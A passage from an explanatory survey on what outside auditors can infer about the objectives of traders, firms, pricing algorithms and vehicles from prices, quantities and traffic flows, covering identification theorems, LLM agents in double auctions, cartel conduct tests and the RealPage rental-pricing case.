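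Stronger assumptions can make the population identifiable. Suppose the auditor knows that each buyer treats the two goods as perfect substitutes at some personal rate, and so spends everything on whichever is the better value. As the relative price changes, buyers switch one after another, and the shifts in total spending show how the money is distributed over the different rates. In the first example, spending doesn't shift at any price, so each buyer must care about only one good. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that identification works when each market demand can come from only one mixture of the basic preferences that the auditor allows. This demanding condition fails as soon as the auditor also allows buyers who like to split their money evenly.

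### Changing who has the money

Redistributing money between buyers can distinguish the two populations without assuming anything more about tastes. Suppose each buyer in the second half gives 5 dollars to a buyer in the first half, so that the first 50 have 15 dollars each and the others have 5. Buyers who split their money evenly still spend 500 dollars on the first good, 375 from the richer half and 125 from the poorer. But if the first half wants only the first good, spending on it rises to 750 dollars.

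The transfer works because it happens to follow the division in tastes. If each half contained 25 fans of each good, the same transfer would leave total spending at 500 dollars. An auditor who doesn't know which buyers prefer which good has to vary incomes one buyer at a time, or at least in many different combinations. If one buyer gets an extra dollar and nothing else changes, the auditor can tell from the total alone how that buyer spends it.

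Brown and Matzkin showed in 1996 that data on individual endowments can also make rationality testable again. Suppose that on Monday a market holds 10 apples and 2 loaves, an apple costs 4 dollars and a loaf costs 1. A trader arrives with 5 apples, worth 20 dollars. The auditor doesn't see what the trader takes home, but the market has only 2 loaves, so the trader must leave with at most 2 loaves and at least 4.5 apples. On Tuesday the market holds 2 apples and 10 loaves, an apple costs 1 dollar and a loaf costs 4, and the same trader arrives with 5 loaves. By the same reasoning, the trader must leave with at most 2 apples and at least 4.5 loaves.

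At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost at most 12.50 dollars, and the trader had 20. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would also have cost at most 12.50 dollars. On each day, the trader could have bought the other day's basket and had money left over, but chose not to. Nobody who has stable preferences and wants more would choose this way. The auditor can conclude this from prices, endowments and totals, without seeing any individual purchases.

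It is easier to refute the claim that people maximise something than to find out what they maximise. Chiappori, Ekeland, Kübler and Polemarchakis proved in 2004 that an auditor can identify each individual's preferences from prices, at least locally, by seeing how equilibrium prices respond as individual endowments vary. Matzkin proved a global version in 2006. The first step of the argument is that an auditor who can vary one buyer's income over some range can learn from total demand how that buyer's demand changes with income. This leaves unknown a part of demand that depends on prices but not on income.

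Total demand can hide a real difference in preferences. Suppose 50 of 100 buyers each need one unit of the first good before anything else, and then split their remaining money evenly between the two goods. The other 50 each already have a unit at home and so buy less. At a price of p, each buyer in the first group spends p/2 more on the first good than someone who splits all their money evenly, and each buyer in the second group spends p/2 less. These differences cancel, so total spending on the first good is always half of all the money, whoever has it. As long as every buyer can afford at least one unit, transferring money between buyers will not distinguish this population from one in which everybody splits their money evenly.

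*Exact inference from finite market data* (Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2021) restates the two assumptions about income effects that Chiappori and colleagues use to exclude such cases. If x(w) is a buyer's demand for a good at income w, with prices fixed, the first assumption is that the second derivative x'' is nonzero for every good, so the way the buyer divides an extra dollar changes as they get richer. This fails in the example with a unit at home, where every extra dollar splits the same way and x'' is zero. The second assumption is that the ratio x'''/x'' differs between at least two goods other than the reference good, so there must be at least three goods.

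Malhotra and colleagues extend the result to finite data. They consider every way of dividing the observed totals among the buyers that fits each buyer's income and keeps each buyer's choices consistent. Each new observation rules out some of these divisions. If a buyer strictly prefers one bundle to another, some finite number of observations is enough to prove it. Incomes need to vary only within limits, but prices must eventually come close to every possible combination. The proof also assumes that preferences meet a smoothness condition, which no finite data set can test.

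However many observations the auditor collects, the buyer's preference between some pairs of bundles remains unknown. Predicting future prices is even harder, because a small error about preferences can cause a large error in the predicted equilibrium price. In general, Malhotra and colleagues can guarantee only prices at which supply and demand nearly match.

A regulator auditing AI agents from outside would have prices and perhaps total sales, but would also need each agent's budget to infer the agents' preferences. The operator of a marketplace where software agents trade from prepaid accounts would have those budgets, and so would the companies that set the agents' spending limits. The method may work better for AI agents than for people, because an operator can change a thousand spending limits in an afternoon, whereas people's incomes change slowly and often for reasons that also change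 what they want.

However, anyone who can see an agent's account can usually see its purchases, so they don't need to reconstruct them from totals. The theorems are more useful if companies disclose budgets but not purchases, or if an auditor sets the budgets in a trial market and records only the totals. The agents' preferences must also stay the same, so an update to the underlying model would make the data unusable. All of these results assume that traders are too small to influence prices, which excludes firms with market power.

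### Efficient markets without profit-seekers

An auditor may not be able to tell from a market's performance even whether the traders are pursuing profit. The standard example is Gode and Sunder's zero-intelligence traders, which bid at random with only one rule, not to trade at a loss, and whose markets were still almost perfectly efficient.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a design from Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who each trade at most one unit per round. The buyers' maximum prices range from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and so do the sellers' minimum prices. In equilibrium, six units trade at $2 each, for a total gain of $7.50.

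In this market, even if traders bid at random, the rule against trading at a loss would tend to match the buyers who value the good most with the sellers who can supply it most cheaply. A buyer with a limit of 3.25 dollars can trade with any seller, but a buyer with a limit of 1 dollar can trade only with the two cheapest. Mistakes also cost little. If a buyer with a limit of 1.75 dollars takes the place of one with a limit of 2.25, the market loses 50 cents, or about 7 percent of the possible gains.

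Struski and colleagues filled this market with language models and instructed them to maximise profit. They ran ten simulations of five rounds for each model. On average, markets of GPT-5.4 mini agents achieved 79 to 91 percent of the possible gains, depending on the round. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 58 to 83 percent, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 only 36 to 67 percent. The GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time and held out for a better price, so many rounds reached their limit of 300 turns before the agents had completed the available trades.

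An inefficient market also reveals little about traders' motives, since agents instructed to seek profit can waste more than half of the possible gains by haggling. Average prices reveal no more. In the first round, the GPT-5.4 agents traded at an average of exactly $2.00, the competitive price, but achieved only 47 percent of the possible gains.

### Orders without names, and bids with them

Many markets publish more than prices. Stock exchanges, for example, release individual buy and sell orders, but without the traders' names. The auditor then sees every order but can't tell which ones came from the same trader. Even with only two traders, there are about 10^30 ways to divide 100 orders between them.

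In *K-SHAP*, Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023) try to group such orders by the strategy behind them. They first train a single model to predict orders from the state of the market, as if one trader had placed them all. For each order, they then calculate how much each feature of the market, such as a recent price rise, contributed to the model's prediction. Finally, they group orders for which the features made similar contributions.

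One simulated market had three strategies: market making (offering to both buy and sell), following price trends, and trading on a belief about what the stock is worth. The method scored 0.50 in this market, on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is no better than chance, while the best alternative scored 0.13. With six strategies, the method's score fell to 0.15. The task is difficult partly because two strategies sometimes lead to the same order in the same conditions, and then the data can't distinguish them.

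Coletta and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against for actual Nasdaq orders, so they tested whether a separate model for each group predicted orders better than a single model for all groups. The separate models reduced the prediction error by 19 to 36 percent, depending on the stock. This is reasonable evidence that the groups differ in some way, but another method reduced the error more on all three stocks. That method's groups were less distinct by a second measure, however.

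Even a perfect grouping would reveal only strategies, and the auditor would still have to infer objectives from them. A program that follows price trends may be trying to profit from them, or to push the price further to benefit a position in another market. Still, the grouping gives the auditor something closer to the behavioural records that inverse reinforcement learning needs. A regulator with legal powers can often do better, because exchanges record who placed each order. Kirilenko and colleagues used these records to study the "flash crash" of 2010 and concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused it.

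When each bid is linked to a bidder, an auditor can estimate how much each bidder values the good. *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (Qian and Yu, 2026) tested this on more than 9,000 double auctions between human participants. The experimenters had assigned every participant a valuation, so the true valuations were known, which is rare in this field.

The method first builds a simulated market by learning to imitate the bids and offers in the data. It then trains an artificial bidder to do as well as possible in that market for any given valuation. Finally, it estimates each real buyer's valuation as the one at which the artificial bidder would have been most likely to make that buyer's bids. The estimates were off by an average of 22.6 units of the auctions' currency, compared with 56.6 for the best of eight alternatives.

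The accuracy of the estimated valuations depends on getting the buyers' attitude to risk right. A bid of 90 might come from a cautious buyer who values the good at 100 and wants to be sure of getting it, or from a bolder buyer who values it at 200 and hopes for a bargain. When Qian and Yu assumed that buyers were cautious, their estimates were systematically too low. They therefore estimate a risk parameter together with the valuations, choosing the one that makes the observed bids most likely, but they fit a single parameter for all buyers.

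The method also assumes that every bidder wants to make a profit, adjusted for risk. Participants in an economics experiment probably do. But if the auditor applied the method to a zero-intelligence trader, which bids at random, it would still return a valuation and an attitude to risk, with no sign that the bids were random. Individual bids add only an estimate of a parameter in an objective whose form the auditor already knows.

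### Fitting a game to the prices

An auditor with only aggregate data can still build a model of the market with unknown parameters, such as the buyers' budgets and tastes, and adjust them until the model reproduces the data. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) develops a general method for this that works even when the auditor sees only a lossy summary of what the players did, such as the market price.

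The method searches for parameters θ and strategies π that together make two things small. One is the distance between the observations o that the model produces and the real ones. The other is the amount that players could gain by abandoning their strategies, which is zero in a Nash equilibrium. The quantity to minimise is

α E‖o − o†‖² + β Σᵢ [uᵢ(ρᵢ, π₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(π; θ)],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, π₋ᵢ is what the others do, and α and β set the relative weight of the two parts. While one half of the algorithm adjusts θ and π to reduce this quantity, the other half looks for the deviations ρ that increase it most. If no deviation helps anybody and the simulated prices match the real ones, the model is a possible explanation of the data.

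This formula does not measure how far θ is from the true parameters. Goktas and colleagues state that they aim to explain the observations, and that recovering the true parameters is impossible unless each set of parameters leads to a different equilibrium. They tested their method on artificial markets with known parameters. In markets where buyers treated goods as perfect substitutes, the method recovered the true parameters in all 500 cases when only the budgets were unknown. When the buyers' tastes were also unknown, it succeeded in 12 percent of cases. Yet players could gain only about 0.012 on average by deviating, so the wrong parameters explained the behaviour almost perfectly. In these tests, the method was given the players' full strategies, which contain much more information than a series of prices.

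They then applied the method to hourly electricity prices and total demand in Spain from 2015 to 2020. In their model, resellers set prices for today's and tomorrow's electricity, and consumers decide how much of each to buy. The model's price forecasts had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical technique that extrapolates from past values. This comparison is not fully reliable, because the training data as described run to the end of 2018 and the test period begins in January 2018, so both methods were trained on a year of the test data.

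Even if the game clearly outperformed ARIMA, that would be weak evidence about what resellers and consumers want. ARIMA contains no objectives, so beating it shows only that the game captures some regularity in the prices that simple extrapolation misses. Goktas and colleagues assumed that consumers treat electricity today and electricity tomorrow as perfect substitutes, and didn't test this against other assumptions. To learn about objectives, an auditor would have to compare the game with a second one whose players want something else, under conditions where the two forecasts differ. In the market with two goods, the models of both populations predict total spending perfectly while incomes stay the same, and their predictions differ only when income is redistributed.

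## Can prices and quantities distinguish rival firms from a cartel?

Unlike traders who are too small to influence prices, a firm with only a few competitors has a reason to think about them, because it can raise the market price by selling less, and the higher price benefits them too. An auditor of such a market usually assumes that firms want profit, and asks whether each firm cares only about its own profit or also gives weight to its rivals' profits, as the members of a cartel do. Economists call this the firms' conduct, and they have been trying to infer it from prices and quantities for more than forty years.

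### Profit weights and the conduct parameter

Suppose N identical firms make the same product, and each chooses its output to maximise

own profit + λ × (the sum of the other firms' profits).

Firms with λ = 0 are independent, and firms with λ = 1 act as a cartel. When a firm sells one more unit, the price falls a little, and every firm loses revenue on the units it was already selling. An independent firm counts only its own share of this loss, which is 1/N. A firm with weight λ also counts a fraction λ of what its rivals lose. Altogether, it counts a fraction

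θ = [1 + λ(N − 1)]/N

of the industry's loss. This fraction is the conduct parameter. It is 1 for a cartel, 1/N for independent firms, and 0 for price-takers, who act as if their output had no effect on the price.

Economists first derived θ from firms' beliefs about how their rivals would react to them. Matsumura and Otani (2024) explain in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* that those beliefs need not match the rivals' actual reactions. Profit weights avoid this problem and in some settings lead to the same equation.

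An auditor who knows θ still has to interpret it, because different objectives can produce the same value. A value of 0.5 fits both two independent firms and ten firms that each give a weight of 4/9 to every rival's profit. Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, point out that an industry alternating between perfect competition and perfect collusion would also average 0.5. A value of 0 is ambiguous too, because two firms with λ = −1, each trying only to earn more than the other, charge the same price as price-takers.

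### Three explanations for one price

A firm expands until the price, minus the part of the loss that it counts, equals its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. For the industry as a whole, this means

P + θQP′(Q) = MC(Q),

where Q is total output and P′(Q), a negative number, is the change in price per extra unit. If demand is P = a − bQ and marginal cost is c₀ + c₁Q, the equation becomes

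P = c₀ + (θb + c₁)Q.

Suppose the auditor knows the demand curve, and demand shifts in parallel, so that a changes but b doesn't. Price and output then move along the straight line this equation describes. After a few such shifts, the auditor knows c₀ and the slope θb + c₁, but no number of parallel shifts can separate θb from c₁. The price may rise with output because firms are taking advantage of stronger demand, or because extra units cost more to make.

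Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, and the market settles at a price of 60 and an output of 40. Two independent firms would produce this outcome if the industry's marginal cost were 20 + 0.5Q. So would a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 20, or price-takers with a marginal cost of 20 + Q. In all three cases P = 20 + Q, so price and output would also be the same in all three industries after any parallel shift in demand.

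| Industry | Marginal cost | Price if P = 100 − Q | Price if P = 120 − Q | Price if P = 140 − 2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-takers | 20 + Q | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Two independent firms | 20 + 0.5Q | 60 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Cartel | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Depending on the explanation, buyers might be paying exactly what the last unit cost to make, or three times as much. At an output of 40, marginal cost is 60 for the price-takers, 40 for the independent firms and 20 for the cartel.

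### Rotating the demand curve

In the last column of the table, the demand curve has pivoted around the original outcome and become steeper. Bresnahan showed in 1982 that such a change can reveal conduct. Price-takers stay at 60, because the new demand curve still crosses their cost curve at the same point. The other firms gain by cutting output, since each unit they withhold now raises the price by 2 instead of 1. The cartel cuts the most because it counts the benefit of the higher price to all its members.

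The auditor knows from the parallel shifts that c₀ = 20 and θ + c₁ = 1. If the price after the rotation is 80 and output is 30, the new slope is (80 − 20)/30 = 2, so 2θ + c₁ = 2. Solving the two equations gives θ = 1 and c₁ = 0, so the firms are a cartel.

A change in the slope of demand alone does not distinguish rival firms from a cartel. If the number of customers doubles and the new ones are just like the old, demand goes from P = 100 − Q to P = 100 − 0.5Q. A cartel with a constant marginal cost of 20 charges 60 both before and after. So do two independent firms that each have a constant marginal cost of 40. An auditor could therefore watch a market grow this way for years without learning whether the firms collude. If demand also shifted to P = 120 − Q at some point, the cartel would charge 70 and the independent firms 66.7.

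Matsumura and Otani prove a general version of this result. Apart from one special case, conduct and marginal cost are unidentifiable exactly when demand has the form

P = Q^α r(X) + s(Q),

where X stands for whatever shifts demand. With α = 0 the shifts are parallel, and with α = 1 they change only the slope. Any other way of shifting demand, including a combination of several changes, moves slope and intercept together and identifies conduct.

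Their theorem corrects one that Lau published in 1982, which economists had long treated as the general form of Bresnahan's result. The rotation in the table is a counterexample to Lau's version. Both demand curves have the form P = 60 + r(40 − Q), with r = 1 before the rotation and r = 2 after. Lau's theorem implies that changes in a single number r can't identify conduct here. Lau had overlooked that the alternative cost function would have to change with demand.

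Whatever rotates demand must not affect the firms' costs. A hot summer may make people less sensitive to the price of ice cream, but it also makes ice cream more expensive to keep frozen, so the auditor again has two unknowns. Researchers also disputed whether the method works in practice. Perloff and Shen argued in 2012 that the variables in the linear model are too closely related to estimate θ. Matsumura and Otani replied with simulations in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2023), where the estimates became accurate with larger samples and properly used demand shifters.

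### When a cartel's discipline depends on demand

All of this treats θ as fixed while demand changes. Corts (1998), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, objected that a real cartel may not behave that way. Its members usually can't enforce their agreement in court, so it survives only if each expects to lose more from future retaliation than it would gain by undercutting the others today. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is unusually high, so the cartel may have to settle for a smaller markup then. The method measures how the price responds to demand, and this response can be weak even if the price is always high.

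Suppose the cartel with a constant marginal cost of 20 charges 60 when demand is P = 100 − Q. When demand rises to P = 120 − Q, it can sustain a price of only 62, not the profit-maximizing 70, and sells 58 units. An auditor who knows that marginal cost is constant, but not its level, would attribute the whole rise in price with output to conduct. The price rose by 2 while output rose by 18, so the auditor would estimate θ at 2/18, or 0.11, and marginal cost at about 56. That θ is the value expected from nine independent firms, but the cartel's actual θ was 1 before demand rose and 0.72 afterward.

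Matsumura and Otani mention one reply, which is to assume that firms play a static game, without considering future retaliation. That may be reasonable in some industries, but an auditor who suspects a secret cartel can hardly assume it. Genesove and Mullin suggest a weaker assumption, that conduct may vary as long as it is unrelated to the demand changes used to estimate it. Corts's cartel violates this assumption too. Economists have also modelled how a cartel's discipline changes over time, but this generally requires more detailed data, such as each firm's output.

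Genesove and Mullin also make a more practical reply, which is to try the method in an industry where the right answer is known.

### The sugar refiners

Genesove and Mullin studied cane sugar refining on the US East Coast between 1890 and 1914. Refiners needed 1.075 pounds of raw sugar to make a pound of refined sugar, and trade newspapers recorded both prices. According to congressional testimony and government audits, the other variable costs were about 26 cents per hundred pounds. Genesove and Mullin therefore knew marginal cost and could calculate conduct directly, by multiplying the markup's share of the price by the price elasticity of demand. The result was about 0.10, equivalent to ten independent firms of equal size. This was surprisingly competitive for an industry with about six firms, the largest of which had an average market share of 63 percent, probably because high prices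 would have attracted new refiners or imports.

They then estimated conduct from seasonal changes in demand, without using the known costs. Demand for sugar rose in summer, when people canned fruit, and buyers became less sensitive to its price. In their linear model, the highest price any buyer would pay rose by 2.09 dollars per hundred pounds. With constant marginal cost, the price should then rise by θ/(1 + θ) times that amount, which is about 1.05 dollars for a cartel and 30 cents for six independent firms. After allowing for the price of raw sugar, the actual rise was 8 cents, which gives an estimated θ of 0.04.

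Genesove and Mullin consider this estimate close to the direct measure, and for many purposes it is. Both rule out a cartel, and the estimate fell by about the right amount during two price wars that followed the entry of new refiners. But it was less than half the direct measure and, unlike the direct measure, couldn't rule out perfect competition.

The error also went in the direction Corts predicted. By the direct measure, conduct averaged 0.16 in the second quarter and fell to about half that in the third, when demand was highest. Prices therefore rose less in the peak season than they would have if conduct had stayed constant, which made the industry look more competitive than it was. Corts had argued that the method does badly mainly when θ is large, so its fairly good performance in a competitive industry is little evidence of how it would do with a real cartel.

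A revolution in Cuba provided a separate test, as the price of raw sugar rose by 68 cents per hundred pounds between the summers of 1896 and 1897, and the price of refined sugar rose by 70 cents. Price-takers would have raised the refined price by 73 cents to cover their extra costs, whereas a monopolist facing linear demand would have raised it by half that. But the comparison depends on the shape of demand. If a one percent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales, a monopolist sets its price at a fixed multiple of its cost, so the monopolist would pass on more than the full cost increase.

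Knowing the costs removed most of these difficulties. In the earlier example, an auditor who learned that the last unit cost 20 to make would know that the firms were a cartel. Auditors of online sellers may sometimes know the costs, if the sellers buy at published wholesale prices. Otherwise they have to treat costs as unknown, which also complicates audits of how much more an agent could have earned.

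### Testing one model of conduct against another

Most firms sell products that differ from their rivals', so there is no single price or total quantity. The modern approach starts with a demand estimation method that Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published in 1995. It assumes that buyers have different tastes and that each picks the product they like best at the going prices. The auditor adjusts the distribution of tastes until the model reproduces each product's actual market share. The fitted model then predicts how many customers a product would lose if its price rose, and which products they would switch to.

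Each hypothesis about conduct then implies a markup for every product. A firm that cares about a rival's profit loses less when a customer switches to that rival, so it charges more. Subtracting the markup from the observed price gives the marginal cost that the hypothesis implies. The auditor can't check this cost directly, but Berry and Haile showed in 2014 how to test it using instruments. The instruments here are variables that affect markups but not the product's own costs, such as the number of competing products, rivals' costs and local customers' incomes. If the hypothesis is right, the part of the implied cost that known cost factors don't explain should be unrelated to the instruments.

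In the earlier example, the rotation of demand serves as the instrument. Suppose the firms are a cartel, so the price goes from 60 to 80 while output falls from 40 to 30. If the auditor assumes a cartel, the implied marginal cost is 20 both times. If the auditor assumes two independent firms, the implied marginal cost rises from 40 to 50. But under that same assumption, the parallel shifts had shown that marginal cost falls when output falls, so it should now be 35. The auditor can reject the assumption of independent firms, because a change in buyers' tastes can't make a product more expensive to manufacture.

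With real data, the demand estimates are never exactly right, so given enough observations a strict test will reject every hypothesis, including the true one. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Firm Conduct*, therefore recommend testing which of two hypotheses fits better. They compare this to deciding a case on the preponderance of the evidence instead of beyond reasonable doubt.

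One weakness of this test is that some instruments barely affect the markups. If a chain charges the same price in hundreds of towns, for example, a rival's higher costs in one town will hardly change it. The test then finds no difference between the hypotheses, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that conduct hasn't changed. Duarte and colleagues provide a statistic that detects weak instruments. They also applied the test to five models of how yogurt manufacturers and supermarkets set prices, using data from 1,309 American stores. Some commonly used instruments were too weak to distinguish the models, while all the strong ones favoured a model in which manufacturers set the retail prices.

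The other weakness is that the better of two hypotheses may still be wrong. Duarte and colleagues give the example of two firms that compete by choosing quantities, while the auditor considers only price-taking and competition in prices. Instruments based on rivals' costs favour price-taking, but instruments based on the products' own features can favour competition in prices. Duarte and colleagues recommend running the test separately with each kind of instrument, because conflicting results are a warning that neither hypothesis is right.

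*A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) proposes a simpler test that doesn't require estimating demand or costs. Competing firms and colluding firms respond differently to the features of other firms' products, so the test builds one set of instruments assuming competition and another assuming collusion, then compares how well each set explains prices. It still relies on assumptions about demand, which are more restrictive if the firms are competing than if they are colluding.

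### Landlords with the same pricing software

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used this approach in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* to study software that recommends rents to American landlords. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used such software, nearly all of it from one company, RealPage. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that it had helped landlords avoid competing, and the case settled in November 2025.

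High rents alone could have an innocent explanation, since good pricing software should help a landlord react faster to the market, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that it did. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings without it. During the recovery, they had higher rents and lower occupancy. But in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users also charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Faster reactions alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Coordination could explain the pattern, but so could higher costs in those neighbourhoods.

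To separate conduct from costs, they estimated demand in ten cities from 2009 to 2019. A building that raised its rent by 1 percent would lose about 3.3 percent of its tenants, but if all the apartment buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only 1.3 percent. Landlords could therefore gain by raising rents jointly. In the model, each landlord using the software maximises

own profit + τ × (the profits of other landlords using the same software).

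Calder-Wang and Kim tested τ = 0 against τ = 1 with a procedure Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson developed to study breakfast cereal makers with shareholders in common, where it favoured separate profit maximisation. A statistic above 1.96 favours joint profit maximisation at the 5% level. From 2009 to 2017, the statistic was 2.93 for users of RealPage's original software and 2.67 for users of its main competitor, LRO. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. RealPage bought LRO at the end of 2017, and the statistic for the combined group in 2018 and 2019 was only 1.48, perhaps because RealPage hadn't yet integrated the two systems.

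Given these demand estimates, joint profit maximisation would raise the average markup in 2019 by about 25 dollars per apartment per month. Across the 4.2 million apartments whose landlords used the software, that comes to about 1.26 billion dollars a year. (The paper gives 1.5 billion, but its own monthly total of 105 million dollars implies the lower figure.)

The evidence that landlords put some weight on other users' profits is stronger than the evidence for any particular weight. Intermediate values of τ also did significantly better than zero in the earlier period, so the test doesn't show that landlords valued each other's profits as much as their own. The test also depends on assumptions about costs. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in PYMNTS that a landlord with limited space may leave an apartment empty in the hope of renting it for more later. Part of the cost of renting now is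 then the lost chance of a higher rent, and this cost rises when landlords expect stronger demand. An instrument that predicts future demand would therefore affect costs as well as markups, which would make it invalid. Calder-Wang and Kim allow marginal cost to rise as a building fills up, but their model is static, and they warn against using it where pricing over time matters more.

Even if the test is right about the markups, it doesn't show that anyone programmed the software to maximise joint profits. Calder-Wang and Kim list several other possible explanations. The software might ignore competitors' reactions, or learning algorithms might have arrived at high rents by themselves. The software might also underestimate how many tenants a higher rent would drive away, an easy mistake because rents tend to be high when demand is strong. A program that makes this mistake while maximising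 only its own client's profit can recommend the same rent as one that gives weight to other landlords' profits. The profit weight describes how the landlords' rents compare with those of independent landlords who understand demand correctly. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that an antitrust authority would have to obtain the algorithm to find out which mechanism is at work.

Sharing information can raise rents too, even if every landlord acts independently. To test whether this could explain the observed rents, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, look for all the marginal costs consistent with those rents if landlords maximised their own profits in a static game, whatever information the software gave them. This is again a feasible set, but of costs instead of objectives. If it contains plausible costs, better information could account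 for the rents. If it doesn't, the rents are too high for any static competition, and landlords must be keeping them high because they expect retaliation if they undercut each other.

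## What do traffic flows reveal about what drivers or vehicles minimise?

Vehicles on a road network may act independently or together. The standard model of the independent case is Wardrop equilibrium, which J. G. Wardrop described in 1952. In this equilibrium, no traveller has a quicker route than the one they are using. It is a Nash equilibrium with so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on congestion.

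Suppose 100 vehicles go into a city every morning, either by a highway that always takes 60 minutes or over a bridge that takes 0.6x minutes with x vehicles on it. Selfish drivers all take the bridge, because it is quicker than the highway until the hundredth vehicle joins. Each vehicle then takes 60 minutes, for a total of 6,000. A fleet operator who wants to minimise total travel time puts only 50 vehicles on the bridge. They take 30 minutes each and the others take 60, for a total of 4,500. The operator stops at 50 because one more vehicle on the bridge would spend about 0.6x minutes there and delay each of the x others by 0.6 minutes, adding about 1.2x minutes to the total. When x is 50, that is about 60 minutes, the same as the vehicle would add by taking the highway.

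Selfish drivers would also put 50 vehicles on the bridge if they disliked congestion enough to count each minute of it twice, or if they paid a toll worth 0.6x minutes of their time. In either case they would treat the crossing as taking 1.2x minutes, so they would stop using the bridge at the same point as the fleet. All three groups would send every vehicle over the bridge if there were 40 in total, and 50 if there were 150. An auditor who only counts vehicles therefore can't tell the groups apart at any level of demand.

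### From flows back to costs

Inferring what drivers minimise from the routes they take is a form of inverse optimisation, which means finding an objective that would make observed decisions optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, use the term "inverse-feasible set" for the objective's parameters that make the decisions exactly optimal. With noisy data this set may be empty, so many methods look for parameters that make the decisions nearly optimal.

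*Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2013) extended this approach from single decision-makers to equilibria. For traffic, the method needs a map of the network, the number of trips between each pair of places, and each road's total flow, capacity m and travel time when empty, t⁰. The method assumes that using a road with x vehicles on it adds t⁰g(x/m) to the total each driver minimises, where g is an unknown increasing function that is the same for every road and driver.

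The observed flows x* are a Wardrop equilibrium if

Σₐ cₐ(x*ₐ)(xₐ − x*ₐ) ≥ 0

for every other set of flows x that serves the same trips, where cₐ is the cost of road a. This condition is called a variational inequality. It means that if every road's cost stayed at its present level, no rerouting could reduce the drivers' combined cost. If some rerouting could, the largest possible saving, ε, measures how far the flows are from equilibrium.

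For example, suppose the auditor sees 50 vehicles on each road and guesses that the bridge takes 0.6x minutes to cross. The combined travel time is 4,500 minutes. If everyone used the bridge and it still took 30 minutes, the total would be 3,000, so ε is 1,500. If the auditor guesses 1.2x instead, both roads take 60 minutes, so rerouting saves no time and ε is zero.

The method searches for the function g that minimises a weighted sum of the size of the savings ε over all observations and the roughness of g. It fixes g at 1 for one chosen road, since multiplying every cost by the same number changes nobody's route. Checking every possible rerouting would take far too long, so Bertsimas and colleagues use duality, a standard technique, to replace these checks with one condition per road for each type of trip. Because the flows are already known, these conditions are linear in g. The result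 is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve even for large networks. The output is a single curve showing how the cost of any road rises as the road fills up.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic in a standard model of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 roads. They added random errors of up to 10 percent to the demand and the flows. The fitted curve closely matched the true one, and it predicted new flows with an average error of about 5.5 percent. They also calculated the range of curves that fit the data about as well, which was narrow in this case. But they calculated all of these curves by assuming that drivers are selfish. They say they aim to predict the system's behaviour and don't claim that the fitted model reflects reality.

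### Why a fleet can look selfish

The bridge is an instance of a general rule. If a road takes t(x) minutes with x vehicles on it, they spend x·t(x) minutes there altogether. One more vehicle increases this total by

d/dx [x·t(x)] = t(x) + x·t′(x).

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2018) points out that minimising total travel time produces the same flows as a Wardrop equilibrium among drivers who each minimise their own travel time plus their marginal external cost, the delay they cause everyone else.

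The rule also works in reverse. Selfish drivers on roads with travel time c(x) produce the same flows as a fleet on roads whose travel time is the average of c between 0 and x. An auditor who doesn't know how long the bridge takes to cross can't distinguish selfish drivers on the real bridge from a fleet on one that takes 0.3x minutes. Whenever each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic and rises with it, flows that fit selfish drivers also fit a fleet on roads with different travel times, and vice versa.

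An inverse method that assumes drivers are selfish can fit a fleet's flows perfectly and still recover the wrong objective. Many traffic models use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, g(z) = 1 + 0.15z⁴, where z is traffic divided by capacity. For a fleet that minimises total travel time, adding the delay each vehicle imposes on others turns this into 1 + 0.75z⁴, so the fleet behaves like selfish drivers who give congestion delay five times the weight. The method would recover this second curve from the fleet's flows.

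*Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (2026) still makes this assumption. It uses a version of the formula, 1 + αz^β, and estimates α and β for each road by finding the values whose selfish equilibrium best matches vehicle counts. If a fleet had produced the counts, the same procedure could fit them by multiplying α by 1 + β. The procedure can also penalise estimates that differ from prior values. If those prior values came from measured delays, a fit that required a much larger α would be a reason to doubt that the drivers were selfish.

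Flows also don't show whether anyone is coordinating the vehicles. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) studies self-driving cars that share the roads with selfish human drivers. If travel times are convex functions of traffic, cars that each try to minimise everyone's total travel time reach the same equilibrium as cars under one central controller. In some networks, selfish and coordinated routing produce the same flows without any change in costs, as on the two identical roads. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) gives further cases in a game with four vehicles.

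### What measured travel times add

Timing the trips removes some of the ambiguity. For each explanation, the table shows how many vehicles would use the bridge and the crossing time the auditor would measure.

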